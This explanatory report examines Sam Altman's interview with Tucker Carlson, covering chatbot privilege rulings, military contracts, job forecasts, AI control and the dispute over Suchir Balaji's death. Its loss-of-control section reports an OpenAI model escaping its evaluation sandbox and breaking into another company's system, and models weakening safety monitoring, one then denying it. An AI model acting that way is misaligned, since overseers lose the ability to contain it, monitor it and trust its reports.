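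Two court decisions from February 2026 show how existing law treats conversations with chatbots. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered documents that a fraud defendant had made with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan protected material that a woman representing herself had made with ChatGPT, because she made it to prepare for her lawsuit. Neither judge created the privilege Altman wants, which would probably require legislation.

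OpenAI has its own reasons for wanting a legal privilege for conversations with AI. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for the company to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news publishers and others suing it over copyright. If users held the privilege, as clients hold attorney-client privilege, they or their families could waive it to sue OpenAI, but if OpenAI could invoke it, the company could keep evidence from the people suing it.

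Even a well-designed privilege would address only a small part of Carlson's question. It would stop prosecutors from reading someone's chats, but a government could still use AI to search camera footage, phone records and messages it already holds. Altman seems to know that people fear this. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he said the industry had explained itself badly, and that the public hears a story in which AI takes their jobs and freedom and is so dangerous that it requires "a crazy surveillance state".

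### Military use

Carlson asked whether OpenAI would let governments use its technology to kill people. Altman said that OpenAI would not build "killer attack drones". He suspected that many people in the military asked ChatGPT for advice, and he did not know "exactly how to feel about that". He said that he would think hard about the purpose of rifles if he made them, whereas a maker of kitchen knives knows only that some will be used to kill people.

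The knife comparison fits a soldier who opens ChatGPT on his own initiative, but not a company that supplies the military under contract, as OpenAI already did. Altman didn't mention to Carlson the partnership OpenAI had announced in December 2024 with the arms company Anduril on defence against drones, or the contract worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon had awarded it in June 2025 for prototypes that included uses in warfighting.

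At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The government had just broken with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. It strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after Altman admitted that the deal had been rushed and looked opportunistic. By 5 March, Fortune was describing a feud between the two companies. Altman's next major interview covered AI's role in war, according to Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview*.

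The limits may be good, but outsiders can't check what happens on a classified network. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about this kind of arrangement because it could give a few officials military AI that nobody else can inspect.

### Jobs

Altman told Carlson that someone had told him about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years, on average, but said he had no idea whether this was true. At a steady pace, about 0.9% of the jobs that have not yet changed would do so each year. Altman instead expected much of the change to come in a short burst, with a long-run total close to the historical one. If half of all jobs changed in ten years, the rate would be about 6.7% a year.

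If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation that shrinks 0.9% a year can do so mostly by not replacing people who leave. At 6.7% a year, many people would have to find different work in mid-career. For the 75-year total to stay near half, almost nothing could change in the other 65 years, and Altman did not explain why AI would stop changing work once it had started.

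Altman was blunter elsewhere. In June 2025 he predicted "whole classes of jobs going away", along with rapidly growing wealth (TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). Late that year he said he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the not very distant future, Fortune reported. The effect on unemployment could vary widely, because if AI takes over a third of the tasks in every job, employers might keep all their staff for other work or dismiss a third of them.

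Altman's most confident forecast was that many people who provide customer support by phone or computer would lose their jobs. Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment in call centres was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

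He was right about the direction, but the fall is modest so far, and the peak came almost two years before his forecast. In the Philippines, though, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported in The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies may be moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones while also automating it, in which case some of the jobs lost in rich countries still exist elsewhere.

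Jobs also give people power, because workers can strike or quit. Someone who loses a job to AI may have less say over how the company runs, even with a more capable chatbot.

### Loss of control

When Carlson asked what downsides worried him, Altman named biological weapons and then "unknown unknowns", effects that nobody has thought to prepare for. Neither man discussed the risk of people losing control of AI systems, which Altman had listed among his main fears at the Federal Reserve conference seven weeks earlier.

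On 11 September 2026, a year after the Carlson interview, Altman gave *Fortune* an hour-long interview that was largely about whether people can control more powerful AI. He said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He also said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. In November he described the danger as ceding the future to far more capable systems when "we can't get it back" (TechRadar, *'We can't get it back'*).

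OpenAI's agents caused serious trouble between the two interviews. A model under evaluation escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then broke into another company's system and came back with an answer. Altman called this incident the company's biggest wake-up call. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month it disclosed two cases of models weakening its safety monitoring during repair work, including the case in which the model then denied it.

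These cases are hard to reconcile with Altman's explanation, at the start of the Carlson interview, of why AI doesn't seem alive. He said that the models "don't do anything unless you ask", which is literally true of these cases because people had given all three models a task. But he added that the models have no sense of agency or autonomy and just sit waiting, which suggests that they do only what people ask. Nobody had asked the model in the sandbox to break into another company. Even the literal claim soon needed qualifying, because fifteen days after the interview OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, which researches topics overnight and presents the results in the morning without a new request, though users have to switch it on.

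OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, so Altman has acted on his stated willingness to stop. A longer pause would test that willingness much more if Anthropic and Google kept training, particularly since Altman told his staff a month after the *Fortune* interview that OpenAI must not fall behind.

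## The death of Suchir Balaji and the public response

Altman told Carlson that OpenAI trained its models on publicly available information and that fair use under American copyright law suited this well. Carlson replied that one programmer had accused the company of "basically stealing people's stuff" and had then "wound up murdered". He meant Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who died in November 2024 at age 26. The San Francisco police and medical examiner concluded that Balaji died by suicide and found no evidence of homicide.

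### What Balaji alleged

Balaji studied computer science at Berkeley and spent almost four years at OpenAI, where he helped gather and organise the internet data used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024. That October he told *The New York Times* that the company was breaking copyright law, and he published an essay on fair use, which lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances.

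American courts weigh four factors in deciding whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work it takes, and its effect on the market for the original. Balaji thought none of them favoured ChatGPT. His main concern was the market, because a chatbot trained on a website's answers can replace visits to it. He cited a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. He added that much of his argument would also apply to other companies' products.

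Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, disagreed that such systems break copyright law. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, thought the essay sounded like it was by a very smart person who was not a lawyer and did not fully understand the subject.

On 18 November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, named Balaji in a court filing as one of several people who might have relevant documents. NewsNation's *Family of dead AI whistleblower Suchir Balaji speaks out* calls him a key witness, which goes further than the filing. He had said that he would testify, but he hadn't revealed any new inside information. His allegations were already in a national newspaper and on his own website, which weakens the theory that somebody killed him to silence him. It doesn't rule the theory out, because he might have known more than he had published.

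### The official findings

Police found Balaji dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November 2024, after his mother reported that she hadn't heard from him for several days. OpenAI said it was "devastated" (Ma, 2024, *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment*). The authorities called the death a suicide from the start but did not publish their evidence until 14 February 2025.

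The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* (2025) gives most of the evidence for ruling the death a suicide. The apartment's only door was deadbolted, and its windows were storeys above the ground and opened only about four inches. Investigators saw no sign of forced entry or disturbance. Balaji had bought and registered the gun in January 2024. Police tests confirmed that it had fired the shot and found gunshot residue on both his hands. He had no other injuries, and the medical examiner believed he had been alone, India Currents reported. Video and key-fob records showed nobody else entering, according to Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026).

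In a joint letter, the medical examiner's office said it had found no evidence for any explanation other than suicide. *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) reported that the police said they had investigated independently and had "insufficient evidence" to find a homicide. The police closed the case.

Some of this evidence is weak by itself. Balaji bought the gun seven months before he left OpenAI, so the purchase is little evidence of what he intended in November. The recent computer searches about brain anatomy mentioned in the report may have been for a non-profit he had been planning, which would combine machine learning with neuroscience. Someone with a copied key might have locked the door from outside. But suicide is a much simpler explanation, because a killer would also have had to get in and out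 without appearing in the records, use Balaji's own gun and leave no sign of a disturbance.

### The exchange between Carlson and Altman

Altman described Balaji as a friend, though not a close one. He said the death had badly shaken him, that he had read everything he could about it, including the medical record, and that he thought it looked like a suicide. Carlson answered that Balaji was "definitely murdered", and told Altman that Balaji's mother believed it had happened "on your orders". When Altman asked whether Carlson believed that himself, Carlson said it was worth looking into. Altman said several times that Carlson sounded as though he was accusing him, which Carlson repeatedly denied.

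Carlson's position was consistent, because a person can believe Balaji was murdered without believing Altman was involved. But his evidence addressed only whether the death was a suicide. None of it connected Altman to the death, and Carlson still put the allegation by Balaji's mother to Altman in front of a large audience.

Altman admitted that the death had "sounded very suspicious" when he first heard of it. A second report describing the bullet's path, probably the one from February 2025, changed his mind. Balaji's parents had said in December 2024 that a private autopsy showed the shot came from an angle their son could not have managed, though their own lawyer would not call it conclusive proof of murder. The official report described a different path. Carlson took Altman's admission as a sign that he himself was "not being crazy", but Altman had those doubts before he saw the fuller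 evidence.

Carlson's case rested on several details, which the medical examiner's report supports in only one instance, and then only partly.

| Carlson's claim | The medical examiner's report |
|---|---|
| There were signs of a struggle | No evidence of disturbance in the apartment |
| There was blood in two rooms | The body was in the bathroom; the investigator's account mentions no blood elsewhere |
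| Somebody had cut the security camera's wires | Not mentioned in the investigator's account |
| There was a wig that was not Balaji's | Not mentioned in the investigator's account |
| Nothing suggested that he was suicidal | His mother knew of no suicidal thoughts or attempts, but said that he had recently been under significant stress, having quit his job and begun looking for another |
| He had just ordered takeaway food and left no note | Neither is mentioned in the investigator's account |

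An omission from the report doesn't prove Carlson wrong, but other evidence bears on some of these claims. *The San Francisco Standard* reviewed police body-camera footage and found that the blood was largely confined to the bathroom, according to Hoodline. If somebody cut a camera's wires, investigators still had enough video to check who had entered. On the wig, Futurism reported that Balaji's mother was having a strange hair sample from the apartment tested. Even if the hair came from somebody else, it would not show when that person had been there.

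Carlson was right that Balaji had recently taken a trip to Catalina Island and had spoken to a relative afterwards. His father thought he sounded normal on that call, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman replied that people who die by suicide often leave no note, and *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025) confirms that most leave none. The lack of a note is therefore poor evidence of murder. If 70% of suicides and all murders leave no note, its absence multiplies the odds of murder by only about 1.4, which matters little if those odds were already low.

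Carlson also complained that San Francisco had refused to investigate, and that "nothing ever happened" after he phoned Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. But Khanna publicly called for a "full and transparent investigation" on the day Carlson's interview with Balaji's mother appeared in January 2025. The authorities published their findings a month later.

### The family's position

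Balaji's parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, believe someone killed their son. In January 2025 they wanted the FBI to investigate, and Ramarao told India Currents that she wanted the killer and whoever gave the order punished. Altman said that he had offered to speak to her and that she had declined.

Some of the parents' complaints about the investigation are reasonable. The city took eleven weeks to publish its evidence, and until then the parents had its conclusion but not its reasons. The medical examiner's paperwork describes the examination as a partial autopsy and gives two different apartment numbers. None of this suggests that anyone else was there.

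The parents hired a former FBI agent as a private investigator, and consultants on bloodstains, firearms and toxicology. According to Hoodline, *The San Francisco Standard* compared the consultants' work with the police footage and the building's records, and concluded that the footage and records did not support many of the family's main claims.

On 31 January 2025 Balaji's parents sued to make the city release its records. The city published the medical examiner's report two weeks later, but it did not convince them that he had died by suicide. It is unclear whether the suit is still open. NewsNation describes a suit against the city as disputing the finding of suicide, but the records suit asked for documents, so winning it would not by itself have changed the finding.

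By May 2026 the campaign had become a full-time effort, according to *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling* (Wang, 2026). The parents still wanted to prove a homicide, but their immediate aim was to have the official ruling changed from suicide to undetermined. This is an easier case to make because they would need to show only that the evidence for suicide is inadequate. They said that new findings, some about ballistics, had emerged that month.

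They have also set up a foundation in their son's name and planned to meet policymakers in Washington about protecting whistleblowers. *San Fransisco Police Rule OpenAI Whistleblower Death a Suicide in Final Report* (Schweller, 2025) quotes their fundraising page, where they had already argued for such protection. Their argument is good however Balaji died, because employees who fear for their careers may keep quiet about wrongdoing. A law California passed in September 2025 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would not have covered a complaint about copyright.

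### Musk and the news coverage

Doubts about the death had spread well before Altman's interview with Carlson. The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower’s death fuels ‘conspiracy theory’ boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson* (2025) describes influential people at both ends of American politics repeating the family's questions. Carlson had interviewed Balaji's mother in January and described her son in the episode's title as a "likely murdered" whistleblower.

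Hours after the Altman interview came out, Musk posted, "He was murdered." In December 2024, he had written more cautiously that Balaji's death "doesn't seem like a suicide". The only major official evidence to appear between the two posts supported suicide. Musk gave no reasons in the new post, and he was suing OpenAI at the time.

Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman of betraying its non-profit mission in order to make money. Altman told Carlson that Musk had left after giving OpenAI a "zero percent chance of success" and had since tried to compete with it and slow it down. A federal court dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that jurors had taken less than two hours to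 decide that he had sued too late.

By then the two disputes had become linked. Balaji's parents attended the trial, and Ramarao told Wang that they wanted to support Musk and draw attention to their son's case.

Most news coverage of the interview focused on the quarrel between Musk and Altman. Lichtenberg and Roytburg called the murder theory baseless and set out the official findings against it. But if The Singju Post's transcript is right, they misquoted the interview twice. They quoted Altman as saying that he had rarely been "accused of murder" in an interview, but in the transcript he breaks off before "murder". They also quoted Carlson as saying "definitely murdered, I think", but in the transcript "I think" begins his next sentence, about signs of a struggle. This made Carlson sound less certain than he was. According to a note under their article, generative AI helped write the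 first draft.

### Religious and moral commentary

Other commentators cared more about the argument over ChatGPT's morals. Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, considered the dispute over Christian or Western principles the important part of the interview. That judgement is sensible, because neither Altman nor Carlson produced new evidence about Balaji's death, while the rules they argued about affect everyone who uses ChatGPT.

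Altman ended his list of influences on his own morals with "my religion", so *The American Spectator*, a conservative magazine, was wrong to complain that he never said "religion". A stronger complaint would have been that he put religion last and didn't explain what it had taught him.

Arianna Huffington, the founder of *The Huffington Post*, wrote about the interview in an essay for *Time*. She had a business connection to Altman through OpenAI's start-up fund, which had helped finance her company Thrive AI Health in 2024.

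Carlson's network returned to the religious argument in November 2025, when it reissued part of the interview under a title about replacing God.
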